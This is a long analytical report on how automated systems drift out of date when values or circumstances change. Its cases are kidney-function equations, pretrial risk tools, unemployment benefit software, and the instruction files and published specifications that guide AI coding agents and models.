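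A national projection that Williams cites shows changes in the same direction. An estimated 434,000 Black adults would newly count as having kidney disease and another 584,000 would move to a more severe stage, while 5.51 million other adults would lose the diagnosis and 4.59 million would move to a milder stage. The percentage changes were smaller than in the military data, at about +11% for Black adults and −20% for other adults. One reason is that the projection also counted people with protein in their urine, who have kidney disease under either equation.

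Robeznieks quotes a larger estimate, that 3.3 million more Black Americans would reach the threshold for stage 3, but it comes from a study that removed the race adjustment, not from a study of the 2021 equation. Estimates of the effect of simply removing the adjustment vary widely. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* (Bragg-Gresham, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts the increase at 981,000.

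These are all recalculations, and there is less evidence about real diagnoses. Epic Research found that by the end of 2022 doctors were diagnosing kidney disease at higher average eGFRs in every racial group, but it could not separate the effect of the new equation from that of a federal kidney programme.

### Correcting the transplant waiting list

Adopting a new equation does not by itself help patients whom the old one has already delayed. Under the 2009 equation, a 50-year-old Black man reached an eGFR of 20 when his creatinine was about 3.8. The 2021 equation gives about 18 for the same creatinine. If his estimate was falling by 3 a year, he should have joined the transplant list roughly seven months earlier.

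In December 2022 the transplant network decided to restore this waiting time. By 3 January 2024, every kidney transplant programme had to identify Black candidates whom the old estimate had delayed and apply to have their waiting times changed. Programmes also had to write to everyone on their kidney lists about the policy, write again to tell them whether they qualified, and confirm to the network that they had complied.

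Few organisations revisit past decisions in this way when they change a rule. The network could do so because patients' records still contained old creatinine results, which centres could use to recalculate the estimates. However, the policy applied to people already registered and could not help anyone who had died waiting or whose doctor had never referred them.

### The case against the new equation

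Williams, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, argues that the only proper standard for an estimate is the measured filtration rate, and that by this standard the change was a mistake. His figures are the median differences between estimated and measured rates in the data that the 2021 equation's developers used to check it:

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
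|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2021, without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

The typical error for Black patients is about the same size as before but in the opposite direction. For everyone else, the new equation is clearly less accurate. The gap between the two groups' errors has grown from 3.2 to 7.5, so two people whose kidneys work equally well may now get noticeably different estimates because one of them is Black.

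An overestimate of kidney function can delay diagnosis and a transplant, while an underestimate can keep a patient from getting a full dose of a drug. *Urological impact of race-free estimated glomerular filtration rate equations* (2024) warns that race-free estimates may exclude more Black patients from chemotherapy and cancer trials. Which mistake is worse depends on the patient, and as with the fraud threshold, somebody has to decide how to weigh the two.

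Williams also argues that the new equation labels healthy Black people as ill. Black veterans whom it classed as having at least stage 3 disease went on to need dialysis or a transplant at a rate of 10.5 cases per 1,000 patient-years, compared with 15.2 for those selected by the old equation. This evidence is weak, because adding people who were just above a threshold to the group below it nearly always lowers that group's average risk. The rate of 10.5 is also more than twice the 4.4 for white veterans under the new equation. Williams would reply that Black patients' kidneys fail faster partly for genetic reasons, which is a separate matter from how well they work today.

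To reduce the conflict, the task force recommended an equation that also uses cystatin C, another substance in the blood. This equation is more accurate and shows smaller differences between Black patients and others, without using race. But the cystatin C test costs more, and in 2019 only 2% of American laboratories in the College's survey offered it themselves.

European laboratories declined to follow the American change. *Prevalence of Hyperkalemia in a Contemporary European Cohort* (2026) reports that the European Renal Association and the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine oppose using the 2021 equation for European populations. The equation overestimates kidney function in white Europeans by about 6, which could delay their care. Many European laboratories had never used the race multiplier, partly because health records there often don't include race.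 They would report 54 for the 50-year-old Black man, while an American laboratory now reports 56.

Europe refused the American equation, but it also wanted a formula without race. The two continents distributed the resulting error differently. European laboratories keep the estimate accurate for the white majority and accept a larger underestimate for Black patients, while the American equation makes everyone's estimate somewhat wrong. International guidelines issued in 2024 encourage each region to use the validated equation that suits it best, according to *Changing from the CKD-EPI to the EKFC creatinine equation* (2025).

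### Values or evidence, and whose

The strongest reason to call this a change of values is that the developers fitted the 2021 equation to the old data. The formula was now required not to use race, but nobody had discovered that the average difference in creatinine was an error. The College of American Pathologists' *Eliminating Race from Equations for Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (2021) explained the move by saying that race is a social construct and citing efforts to remove bias from health care. CAP Today's *Pathology, lab organizations endorse use of CKD-EPI 2021 race-free equations* described a search for an approach that "balanced social justice with scientific rigor".

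Evidence still played a part in the decision. Critics of the multiplier made factual claims, for example that it worked poorly in several African countries, and the task force compared the accuracy of its options. Williams is probably right that the task force ruled out race before it compared equations, but that doesn't make the decision irrational. A profession can reasonably accept some loss of accuracy for an aim it cares about if it admits the loss, and the equation's developers reported the loss in this case.

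Kidney specialists already valued fairness when the 1999 equation was introduced. Mohottige and colleagues recall that people saw the equation as an advance in equity because the study behind it included Black patients and women. Fairness then seemed to require the same estimate for people with equal kidney function, but by 2021 it seemed to require the same estimate for people with the same creatinine, age and sex. As long as average creatinine differs between groups with equal kidney function, no formula based on those three inputs can satisfy both requirements. In van de Poel's taxonomy, this is the type of value change in which people derive new requirements from a value they already held.

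It is harder to say whose change it was. Students and activists had pressed for it for years, and some laboratories acted before the task force reported. The VA's own researchers helped to lead the task force, so the new equation reflected a view that some of the VA's own people had helped to form. A transplant centre had to comply whatever it thought, so for the centre the same event was a context change. When the lag begins also depends on the organisation. In March 2022 nearly a quarter of the laboratories that answered the College's survey had not heard of the new equations. As far as they knew, their formula was still up to date, although the national bodies for kidney medicine had asked them to replace it six months earlier.

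## Courts and benefit systems after the rules changed

Courts and benefits offices seldom have replacement software ready when the law changes, whereas laboratories could correct their kidney formula by installing a published replacement. A new law can also change the behaviour that the software predicts.

### Risk scores that predate bail reform

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. Under money bail, defendants who can't pay a deposit stay in jail. In the 2010s many states and counties tried to jail fewer people because they couldn't pay, and many of them gave judges a statistical risk assessment tool as part of the reform.

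To build such a tool, developers study past defendants and assign points to facts associated with missed court dates or new arrests. A defendant under 30 might get three points and an older defendant one. The total places each defendant in a category. The tool's forecast for that category is how often past defendants in it missed court or were arrested again. A chart called a decision-making framework then recommends release, supervision or detention.

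Koepke and Robinson, in *Danger Ahead* (2018), argued that many pretrial risk assessment tools make "zombie predictions", which are based on data from a bail system that no longer exists. Developers need old cases to build these tools. Colorado, for instance, released a revised tool in October 2012 and enacted a sweeping bail reform in May 2013, so the tool's data came entirely from the old system.

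The reforms then lower the risk. Many defendants miss court because they forget the date or can't leave work, and few flee. In a New York City experiment, text-message reminders cut missed court dates by 21%, and messages with more information by 26%. But the tool doesn't factor in reminders. If 30% of defendants in some category used to miss court, those messages would reduce the figure to about 22%, while the tool would still forecast 30%. The framework may then recommend jail or an ankle monitor for people who would have returned to court after a text message.

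Koepke and Robinson expected the end of money bail to reduce risk too, because research suggests that time in jail before trial makes people more likely to commit crimes afterwards. One study they cite looked at defendants in Harris County, Texas, whose bail was only $500. It estimated that releasing them all immediately would have freed 40,000 more people before trial between 2008 and 2013, and that the group would have committed 1,600 fewer felonies and 2,400 fewer misdemeanours.

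Bail reform is therefore a value change that may also bring a context change. The county gives more weight to defendants' liberty than before, and the people it releases may behave differently. Retraining the tool on recent cases would correct the forecasts, but someone would still have to decide whether a 22% chance of missing court justifies jailing a person.

Not every zombie prediction is a case of specification drift, because a tool can be outdated from its first day. In Colorado, the tool came before the reform. In New York City, however, the agency that advises judges on pretrial release announced in 2017 that it would build a new tool from data for 2009 to 2015, which predates the citywide programme of supervised release that began in March 2016.

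### Forecasts and results in Colorado

Koepke and Robinson compared forecasts with what released defendants went on to do. They looked at Colorado's tool and at the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a national tool that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation built from nearly 750,000 cases. These are the results for the highest-risk category:

| Tool and place | Outcome | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
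| Colorado tool, Denver, 2014 | Missed court | 49% | 23% |
| Colorado tool, Mesa County, 2014 | Missed court | 49% | 15% |
| Colorado tool, Denver, 2014 | New offence | 42% | 20% |
| Colorado tool, Mesa County, 2014 | New offence | 42% | 28% |
| PSA, validation sites | Missed court | 40% | 30% |
| PSA, validation sites | New offence | 55% | 52% |

The forecasts of missed court dates were about right for the lowest category, but the errors grew as scores rose. The tools were therefore least accurate for the people judges were most likely to detain.

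However, bail reform may not have caused these errors. Only 20% of defendants in Denver's highest category missed court in 2013, and the reform became law partway through that year. The tool's designers had also expected about a third of defendants to fall into the top two categories, but in Denver about half did, and this was already true in 2012. The top category held 22% of defendants rather than the expected 8%, so it probably included many less risky people. The records also cover only released defendants, so if judges kept the riskiest people in the category in jail, the rest would do better than forecast.

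Reforms do not always reduce risk. Koepke and Robinson themselves cite a study of Kentucky, where a new risk tool and other changes led to slightly more missed court dates and more crime before trial. A tool trained on older data would have underestimated the risk there. The mechanism behind zombie predictions is sound, but a court can only tell whether its forecasts are too high or too low by checking its own recent records.

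### The violence flag in Chicago

Cook County, which includes Chicago, began using the PSA in 2015. From 18 September 2017, an order from the county's chief judge required judges to set affordable bail and impose the least restrictive conditions they could. The court published figures on what happened after the order took effect.

Besides its scores, the PSA flags a few defendants who may commit a violent crime if released. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* reported that 99% of flagged defendants released between October 2017 and December 2018 faced no new violent charge. In the data behind the tool, 7% of people with the highest violence score had been rearrested for a violent crime. The forecasts for crime in general were also far too high. In the category with the highest risk of any new offence, 24% of released defendants faced new charges, compared with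 55% in the original data.

The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Model Bond Court Dashboard*, which covers three more months, shows that the flag applied to 4.1% of released defendants. Of these, 1.1% faced a new violent charge, compared with 0.6% of the others. For every 10,000 people released, four or five of the roughly 410 with the flag faced a new violent charge, as did about 58 of the 9,590 without it. Flagged defendants had a somewhat higher risk, but more than nine-tenths of those who faced a new violent charge had not been flagged.

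Figures from before the order make this weaker support for Koepke and Robinson than it first appears. Austin and Naro-Ware (2020), who defend the reform in *Why Bail Reform is Safe and Effective*, report that 0.7% of all released defendants faced a new violent charge in the 15 months before the order and 0.6% in the 15 months after it. The court followed the earlier group for an average of 243 days and the later group for only 154, so the later group had less time to be charged, which lowers its figure. Since the overall rate was about as low before the reform, the reform can hardly explain why so few flagged defendants faced violent charges.

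Part of the explanation may be the definition of violence. The court counted only murder and non-negligent manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated battery. According to Austin and Naro-Ware, the Chicago Tribune added domestic violence, simple assault and lesser battery, and the share of released defendants with a new violent charge rose from 0.6% to 2.4%. The ABA Journal's *Number of crimes committed by released arrestees jumped after Chicago-area bail reform* reports that the court's own study included only the first new charge against each person, so it would have missed a robbery that followed a shoplifting charge.

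The MacArthur Foundation's *Cook County bail reform had no effect on new criminal activity* summarises a later study by Loyola University Chicago that addressed several of these criticisms. Both before and after the reform, about 3% of released defendants had a new violent case and 17% had a new case of any kind. Missed court dates rose from 17% to 20%, even though the chief judge had ordered the county to set up a reminder system by December 2017. One possible reason for the rise is that judges were now releasing people they would once have jailed, some of whom were less likely to return.

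The tool's forecasts were badly wrong for Chicago, but they had probably been wrong since 2015, because its developers had used data from other places. On this evidence, the problem in Chicago was mostly a poor fit from the start rather than drift.

Judges' decisions also affect how well the flag seems to work. More than half of Cook County's high-risk defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended, and those whom judges released were presumably the safer ones. A spokesman for New Jersey's courts made a similar point to The Appeal. New Jersey released 96% of defendants, and 14% of those in its highest risk category were rearrested for violent crimes. Kentucky released 69%, and 3% of its flagged defendants were rearrested for violent crimes. Cook County released 84% but had the lowest rearrest rate, perhaps because it defined violence narrowly.

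### Two generations of young Chicagoans

Risk can also change for reasons unrelated to the courts. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model based on one generation works for the next. It matched Illinois arrest records up to 2020 to a long-running study of Chicago children, which had collected details about the families, temperaments and neighbourhoods of 1,057 people.

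The researchers trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. They then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s. One model used six standard risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's caregiver. Another used 35. They also tried predicting arrests between 19 and 24, with arrest at 17 or 18 as an added factor.

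To measure the error, Montana and colleagues compared predicted probabilities with actual arrests. A slope of 1 means the predictions were right on average, and a slope of 0.5 means arrests were about half as common as predicted.

| Model trained on the older group | Slope for the younger group | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|
| Six factors | 0.53 | 89% |
| 35 factors | 0.64 | 56% |
| Six factors and recent arrest | 0.60 | 67% |
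| 35 factors and recent arrest | 0.74 | 35% |

For the older group, the first two slopes were 0.97 and 0.99. A model nearly always fits the people it was trained on better than it fits other people, so some decline was to be expected, but hardly one this large. The overprediction appeared among Black, Latino and white participants, and it was nearly the same when the researchers left out drug arrests, which depend heavily on police priorities.

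The risk factors had changed, so scaling every prediction down would not have fixed the models. For example, having an immigrant caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group and a higher risk in the younger group. When the researchers trained a second set of models on the younger group, only about half of the people in the riskiest quarter were the same under the old and new models.

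The Harvard Gazette's *How social change brings bias to predictive models* explains that the older group grew up amid high crime and the war on drugs, while the younger group came of age as crime fell and policing changed. Earlier work on the same people suggested that changes in behaviour and in law enforcement contributed about equally to the difference in arrests. The test for drift misses gradual changes like these.

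The study is good evidence that old data can produce large errors within a decade or so, but it is weaker evidence about the tools that courts use. Its participants were a cross-section of young Chicagoans rather than defendants, and the researchers built the models themselves. The models also predicted several years ahead, whereas a pretrial tool only has to cover the months before a trial. Arrests have since stopped falling in many places, and a model trained on people born in the 1990s might underestimate the risk for the next generation.

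Montana and colleagues recommend more frequent updates. They note that tools commonly go ten years or more without one, and that until 2020 New York City predicted missed court dates with a tool from 2003. Sampson (2026) later argued in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* that updating alone cannot solve the problem. This must be true of long-range predictions, because developers can't know who will be arrested by age 24 until people reach that age. Even their newest model is therefore based on an older generation than the one it scores. A pretrial tool can be trained on last year's cases, so 17 years without an update is harder to excuse.

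### Unemployment insurance in 2020

Old software can also affect which rules a government adopts. American unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's lost wages, and each state runs its own programme on its own computer system. When the pandemic struck in March 2020, 28 states still used systems written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, while the other 22 had replaced theirs.

According to *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2024), policymakers wanted to increase unemployment benefits by raising the replacement rate, the share of a worker's former wages that the benefit covers. Changing the calculation in every state's system would have caused long delays, so Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to every claim until the end of July.

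To see the difference, take a state that normally pays half of a worker's weekly wage $w$, and ignore its upper limit on benefits. With the supplement, the replacement rate became

$$0.5+\frac{600}{w}$$

A worker who had earned $600 a week received 150% of her old wage, while one who had earned $1,500 received 90%. Anyone who had earned less than $1,200 received more than their old wage, as did most recipients across the country. A rule replacing 80% of everyone's wages, for example, would have treated them all alike, but the states' software could not have applied it in time.

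The claim about Congress's motives rests on what one adviser to the Speaker of the House told Navarrete. It is plausible, because even the flat supplement and the other new rules were hard to carry out. Congress had also made self-employed and gig workers eligible for the first time. Wisconsin's system had about 8.6 million lines of code after 50 years of additions. In 2020 it rejected over 250,000 claims that staff then had to examine by hand, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in a normal year. The unit that handled them grew from 16 people to 140. In June the state was still processing claims from March.

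If the adviser is right, Congress adjusted the law to suit the software before passing it, so the rule it would have preferred never appeared in the statute. Measuring the time between a new law and the software update would therefore miss part of the harm from outdated systems.

### Navarrete's comparison of the states

Navarrete estimated what the old systems cost by comparing credit and debit card spending in the two groups of states. The data came from a company whose records cover about 10% of American card spending. The method, two-way fixed effects, removes lasting differences between states and changes that affect all states on the same day. Navarrete used it to test whether spending fell further in the COBOL states after 13 March 2020, when the President declared a national emergency.

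Spending fell 4.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than in other states over the rest of the year. But COBOL states also tended to vote Democratic, and their residents were more cautious about Covid-19, so they might have spent less anyway. When Navarrete controlled for each state's Republican vote in 2016, the gap shrank to 2.8 points. With further controls, including Covid-19 cases, poverty and unemployment, it was between 2.4 and 2.8 points. Navarrete calculates that this lowered national output by at least $105 billion, and suggests that all 28 states could have modernised for less than $500 million. The $500 million estimate is extrapolated from a single contract in Wisconsin, where the price could still rise.

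Payments were also later in the COBOL states. The share of claims that took more than 70 days to pay rose by 2.1 percentage points more there than elsewhere, or by up to 4.4 points with other controls. The old systems had worked well enough until the volume of claims and the rules both changed in the pandemic. Before then, long delays were slightly less common in COBOL states than elsewhere.

The estimated effect on spending seems too large for such a modest difference in delays. Navarrete cites another team's estimate that the whole $600 supplement raised total spending by 2.7%. Slower payment in some states is unlikely to have reduced spending by as much as the entire supplement increased it. Navarrete's estimate does include knock-on effects on local businesses, and his data leave out the time people spent trying to file a claim. Even so, the estimate fell so much after he controlled for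 a single political factor that other differences between the states may account for some of the remaining effect.

It is also unclear how much of the delay was specification drift. A system that crashes because ten times as many people use it has too little capacity and would crash even if the rules had stayed the same, whereas one that turns away a newly eligible gig worker has an outdated specification. Both happened in the same weeks, and comparing COBOL states with the rest can't separate their effects. The comparison also can't separate the effect of COBOL from the effects of the things that often come with it, such as old mainframes and websites that don't work on a phone. Navarrete points out that COBOL can do anything a newer language can.

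### New software and Michigan's payment holds

States with modern systems also had serious trouble. In every month from July to December 2020, more than 15% of their claims took over 70 days to pay, compared with less than 2.5% before the pandemic. Florida's modernised system shut out anyone who couldn't use the online tools.

The best account of these projects is a 2020 report by The Century Foundation, the National Employment Law Project and Philadelphia Legal Assistance, which campaign for or represent workers. By 2016, states had abandoned 26% of their modernisation projects, and another 38% were late, over budget or missing important features. States that finished often paid claims faster afterwards, but they also refused more of them, and the quality of their decisions fell. The report attributes the extra refusals to stricter online checks on whether people were looking for work. A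 new system can therefore introduce new policy as well as implement existing policy.

Michigan had one of the most notorious modern systems, which wrongly flagged workers for fraud and could cut off benefits at every stage of a claim. A new governor then chose someone who had represented claimants to run the agency. The new leadership looked for unnecessary holds on payments in the system and switched them off. During the first surge of pandemic claims, Michigan was the second fastest at processing new benefits among the ten states with the most claims. It was also one of the first states to pay the new benefits for gig workers.

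The fraud algorithm was faulty from the start, so it is not an example of drift. The previous managers had presumably accepted the holds as a reasonable precaution, but the holds became unacceptable when people who cared more about prompt payment took over. The new managers updated the software to reflect this change in values without replacing the system. They had to find the holds first, which suggests that an agency's leaders may not know which of their predecessors' priorities its software still enforces.

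The outcome is less certain than the report suggests. Michigan might have paid quickly for other reasons, such as its staffing or the mix of claims. A hold also gives someone time to check a claim, so removing it can allow fraud, and the report was written during the pandemic, too early to measure any resulting losses.

### What case reports can and cannot establish

Cases like these can prove that specification drift happens, since one well-documented example is enough. They can also show how it happens, often in details that a survey would miss. For example, a questionnaire wouldn't have revealed that Michigan's software contained holds its new leaders didn't want, or that Congress may have picked a flat sum because state computers couldn't handle a percentage.

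Nobody can tell from the published cases how common drift is. Suppose 1,000 public offices use automated systems, and newspapers report 25 cases of drift. The same 25 reports could appear if 50 systems had drifted and journalists found half of them, or if 500 had drifted and journalists found one in twenty.

The cases that people hear about are also unusual. Journalists and lawyers look for many victims and a culprit, which favours systems that failed badly and suddenly. It also favours systems that were wrong from the start, such as Robodebt, because a scandal is easier to prove when officials ignored advice at the time. A slow decline in a system that nobody complains about is unlikely to make the news. Successes are selected too. The Century Foundation included Michigan's holds in its report because it wanted an example for other states to follow, and an agency that regretted switching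 off its holds would have been less suitable.

People who write reports after a failure may also settle on the most obvious cause. In Chicago, the rate of violent charges was about as low before bail reform as after it. Bail reform had been an obvious explanation for the low rate, and without the earlier figures the case would have seemed a clear example of drift.

Comparisons that include systems with no known problem are more informative. Navarrete's study covers all 50 states, whether or not their systems failed, and the survey of kidney laboratories contacted thousands of laboratories without knowing which had switched. Records on risk assessment tools are much thinner. More than 40 jurisdictions used the PSA by 2019, but The Appeal found that only a handful had published data on its accuracy. Matthew DeMichele, who led the Kentucky study of the tool, said that many places don't collect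 enough data to evaluate their pretrial programmes, and doubted that many judges know how often defendants in their own courts fail to appear. Without that number, neither the court nor anyone trying to count outdated tools can tell whether the court's tool is out of date.

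## How written instructions for AI systems are kept up to date in practice

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which automatically stores every version of every file and the date of each change. If the project uses AI coding agents, their instruction file is usually in the same repository. Anyone can read the repository of an open-source project, so a researcher can look up when a team renamed a folder and when, if ever, somebody corrected the instructions to match.

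Instruction files are common, but most are new. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found them in 66.2% of the popular repositories it examined and 50.2% of the less popular ones. In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) found that the median instruction file was 220 days old in some of the most popular projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. The evidence therefore covers months rather than the decades available for the kidney formula.

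### How often people edit the files

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 public repositories for *Agent READMEs* (2025). Developers had revised 67% of the files written for Claude Code, and about 60% of those written for OpenAI's Codex and for GitHub Copilot.

The researchers also read 100 of these later edits. In 92 of them, the developer added, reworded or removed an instruction. The other eight were purely cosmetic or explanatory. Successive edits were typically one to three days apart. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers treat the files as a working part of the project and update them as it develops.

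The time between edits is weaker evidence of careful maintenance than it seems, because it leaves out the period after the last edit. If a developer edited a file five times in its first week and then forgot about it, the short intervals would make it look carefully maintained.

Developers added instructions in 66 of the 100 edits, reworded them in 32 and removed them in 19. Adding an instruction does not fix an outdated one, which has to be reworded or removed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) describes a survey in which developers said they changed their rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, usually by adding something it must not do. Developers who work this way would notice an agent that misbehaves, but might not notice one that follows a rule the team has dropped.

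*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of popular public repositories, found that developers had edited 81.8% of instruction sets after creating them, and that 74.0% of the individual instructions included no reason. A developer who comes across an unexplained instruction a year later can't easily work out its purpose, and may well decide it is safer to leave it alone.

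### The company figure

Other researchers describe the situation much less favourably. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found that agents usually follow an outdated file. To show that outdated files are common, they wrote that most files "are never brought up to date". They cited findings that companies never modified 73.8% of their AI configuration files after first saving them, and that the instruction files in 23.0% of public repositories referred to code that no longer existed. Xu and Wu report both figures correctly, but the original papers support narrower conclusions.

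The 73.8% comes from *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 441 private repositories at 27 companies. Only 217 of the repositories contained any AI configuration files. The percentage is a share of files, not of repositories or companies, and it covers settings, saved commands, how-to guides and descriptions of specialised agents as well as instruction files.

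Just 38 repositories, those with the most elaborate set-ups, contribute about 600 of the 1,046 files in the sample, an average of 15.8 each. By this measure, a team that edits its main instruction file every week but never changes its 14 saved commands would have left 93% of its files unmodified, even though the commands may still work well.

The study also covered only about 14 months, so files added near the end had just a few weeks to change. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that a team's first configuration will probably govern its agents "for the life of the project", but that is a long extrapolation from 14 months of data.

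| Source | What it counted | Share edited after creation |
|---|---|---|
| *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* | Instruction sets in popular public repositories | 82% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Instruction files in public repositories where agents contribute code | 59–67% |
| Ghimire and Damian | Instruction files in public projects | 62% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | AI configuration files of all kinds in company repositories | 26% |

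The census has the highest figure partly because it treated all the instructions in a repository as one set, so an edit to any file presumably counted as a change to the set. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues took their repositories from a list of projects where agents were already contributing code, so people had a reason to maintain the instructions. The companies had volunteered for research on AI in software development, and some of their files may be for tools that hardly anyone there uses.

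Companies may also be worse at keeping these files up to date. In most of the company repositories that had such files, only one or two people had ever worked on them, so there may be nobody to take over when those people leave. In an open-source project with hundreds of users, somebody is more likely to notice a mistake. But no study has counted the same kind of file in the same way in both settings, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from differences in counting.

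### Whether the instructions match the code

The number of edits to an instruction file does not measure whether it is still correct, so several studies have compared the instructions with the code.

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) took a program that finds outdated references in ordinary software documentation and ran it on 612 AI instruction files from 356 public repositories. The program lists the functions, files and libraries that an instruction file mentions and flags any that were in the code when the team first added the file but have since disappeared. It flagged at least one in 82 repositories (23.0%).

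The program flagged only 230 of 18,048 references (1.3%) as outdated, but 23.0% of repositories had at least one flag because the average repository had about 50 references. The median affected repository had one flag. One of the researchers checked 50 flags by hand and found that 32 were genuine, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. If those 50 are typical, the true share of affected repositories might be between 15% and 20%. It could be higher, because the program could not detect outdated references that developers had added in later edits. Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that the method works, not as a precise estimate.

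Ghimire and Damian checked far more files. They extracted 41,090 mentions of files and folders from the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects and couldn't find 5.3% of them in the code. They reviewed 180 of the missing ones by hand. Many were examples or weren't paths in the repository, and only 42% were real errors. This implies that about 2.2% of all the mentions were wrong. The estimate for the same projects' README files, which introduce a project to human readers, was similar at 3.5%.

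They also used the projects' histories to separate instructions that were wrong from the start from those that became wrong later, as the test for drift requires. They estimated that about 56% of the real errors had been there from the start and the other 44% came from instructions that had gone out of date. Some instructions in the first group described folders that the team had planned but never built.

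Ghimire and Damian followed 44,732 mentions that were correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months. In that time 1,151 went out of date, and 12% of projects had at least one outdated mention. A typical project has nine such mentions, so at that rate about one would go out of date each year.

Developers fixed 61% of the outdated mentions, usually in the same commit that moved or deleted the code. The ones they missed tended to stay, and 445 were still in the files at the end of the study, a median of 59 days after the code had changed. A developer who is moving a folder may remember that the instructions mention it, but a week later nobody has a particular reason to check.

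Gholinejad's results look much worse. In the median instruction file that named any paths, 22% of those paths could not be found. But the program looked for a bare file name only in the project's top folder or beside the instruction file, so it counted a file stored anywhere else as missing. When Gholinejad left out bare names and some other doubtful cases, the median fell to 9.5%. Ghimire and Damian's program accepted files in more locations, and they corrected for false alarms by hand, so their estimate is more reliable. Gholinejad also presents a tool for keeping project knowledge up to date, and the case for that tool is stronger if the problem is large.

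In Gholinejad's study, half of the files had gone at least 48 days without an edit, and half had gone unedited through at least 229 changes to the project. Files left unedited through more changes did not have more broken paths. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.15, which counts against the idea that instructions decay steadily. The time since a file's last edit therefore seems a poor guide to its accuracy, which is another reason not to read the 73.8% as a measure of outdated instructions.

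Xu and Wu give dated examples. Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages. For 13 days afterwards, a file of instructions for agents still listed the dashboard as using version 18 and included a direction to avoid the newer version's techniques. For 24 days, the repository of OpenAI's Codex contained instructions for agents to update a document that no longer existed. Both cases pass the test for drift, and both teams corrected their instructions far faster than the laboratories that took years to change their kidney formula. But the maintainers eventually corrected every file in Xu and Wu's examples. A file that nobody ever corrects has no end date, so examples like these make the delay look shorter than it is.

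### Instructions that are ahead of the code

Some instructions conflict with the code from the start, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that the instructions are out of date. Ghimire and Damian also examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. They confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written. In 26 of these cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file.

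Many of these rules seem to describe what the team wants the code to become. One told agents not to use a library called MUI because the team was "actively removing it". The code used MUI in 132 places when the team wrote the rule and in 74 at the end of the study. The rule was up to date, although the code did not yet match what the team wanted.

Another project had a rule against agents using a certain data library in its business code. The code used the library in 107 places when the rule was written and in the same number later. The team may still plan to remove the library, or it may have given up and forgotten to delete the rule. Only the team can say which, because the repository would look the same either way. Of the other rules, the checking program found only four that the code obeyed at first and broke later.

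Comparing an instruction with the code can show that the two disagree, and often when the disagreement began. But it can't show what the organisation now wants unless somebody has written that down as well, which seriously limits what it can reveal about specification drift.

### How AI developers revise their own specifications

Some AI developers publish the documents that set out how their models should behave. These contain many more statements of values than a coding project's instructions do. OpenAI released its first Model Spec in May 2024 and a much longer version in February 2025. It issued several more versions that year and kept the old ones online, dated, so anyone can compare them.

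The October 2025 version extended the guidance on self-harm to cover users who show signs of delusion or mania, and added a section on supporting users' relationships with other people instead of encouraging dependence on the model. In December OpenAI added principles for users under 18, explaining that teenagers have different needs from adults. OpenAI presumably already cared about teenagers' safety, so in van de Poel's taxonomy this looks like deriving new requirements from an existing value.

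Anthropic has published fewer versions. In May 2023 it released a constitution for its Claude models, a list of short principles drawn partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a long document that explains the reasoning behind its guidance. Anthropic argued that a model needs to understand the reasons for behaving in a certain way to act well in unforeseen situations. It also said it expected to revise the document and that parts would probably look mistaken in hindsight. Unlike the typical instruction for a coding agent, the new constitution gives reasons, which may help a reader recognise outdated guidance.

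These histories show that both companies revise their specifications, but not how promptly. The date on a version shows when the text changed, not when the company began to want something different, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay the way they can for the kidney laboratories. A company may also change how it trains its models without publishing a new document. When it does publish a new version, it still has to train or adjust its models to follow the new text, and a business that stays with an older model may keep the older behaviour.

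### From coding conventions to an organisation's values

Most of the statements that researchers have checked in instruction files are unusually easy to verify, such as claims that a folder exists. A program can test thousands of them in an afternoon. Even in software, instructions about broader aims are rare. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 75.9% of a sample of files explained how to test the code, but only 14.8% mentioned security. If a team decided to put users' privacy ahead of speed without renaming any folders, the path checks would not detect the change.

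None of these studies covers the instructions a bank writes for its customer service assistant or a government department writes for its benefits chatbot. Organisations seldom publish such prompts or their past versions, and there is usually no code to compare them with. An auditor could compare a shop's refund prompt with its staff handbook, but would need access to both and a way to check that the handbook was up to date.

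## Controlled tests of AI agents given outdated or incomplete instructions

An outdated instruction does little harm if the agent ignores it. Researchers have tested whether agents do so by giving them instructions that were outdated, incomplete or newly replaced, often comparing the results with runs in which the instructions were right. The agents mostly followed the text they had, even when they could see evidence against it.

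### Instruction files that contradict the code

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. In every project, the code consistently used one set of conventions while the file prescribed another. For example, the file might require agents to report progress with "print", Python's basic command for displaying text, when every existing module used a more elaborate logging system. Other conflicts affected the program's behaviour, such as how it stored amounts of money. Each feature involved four or five of these conflicts, and the request mentioned none of them.

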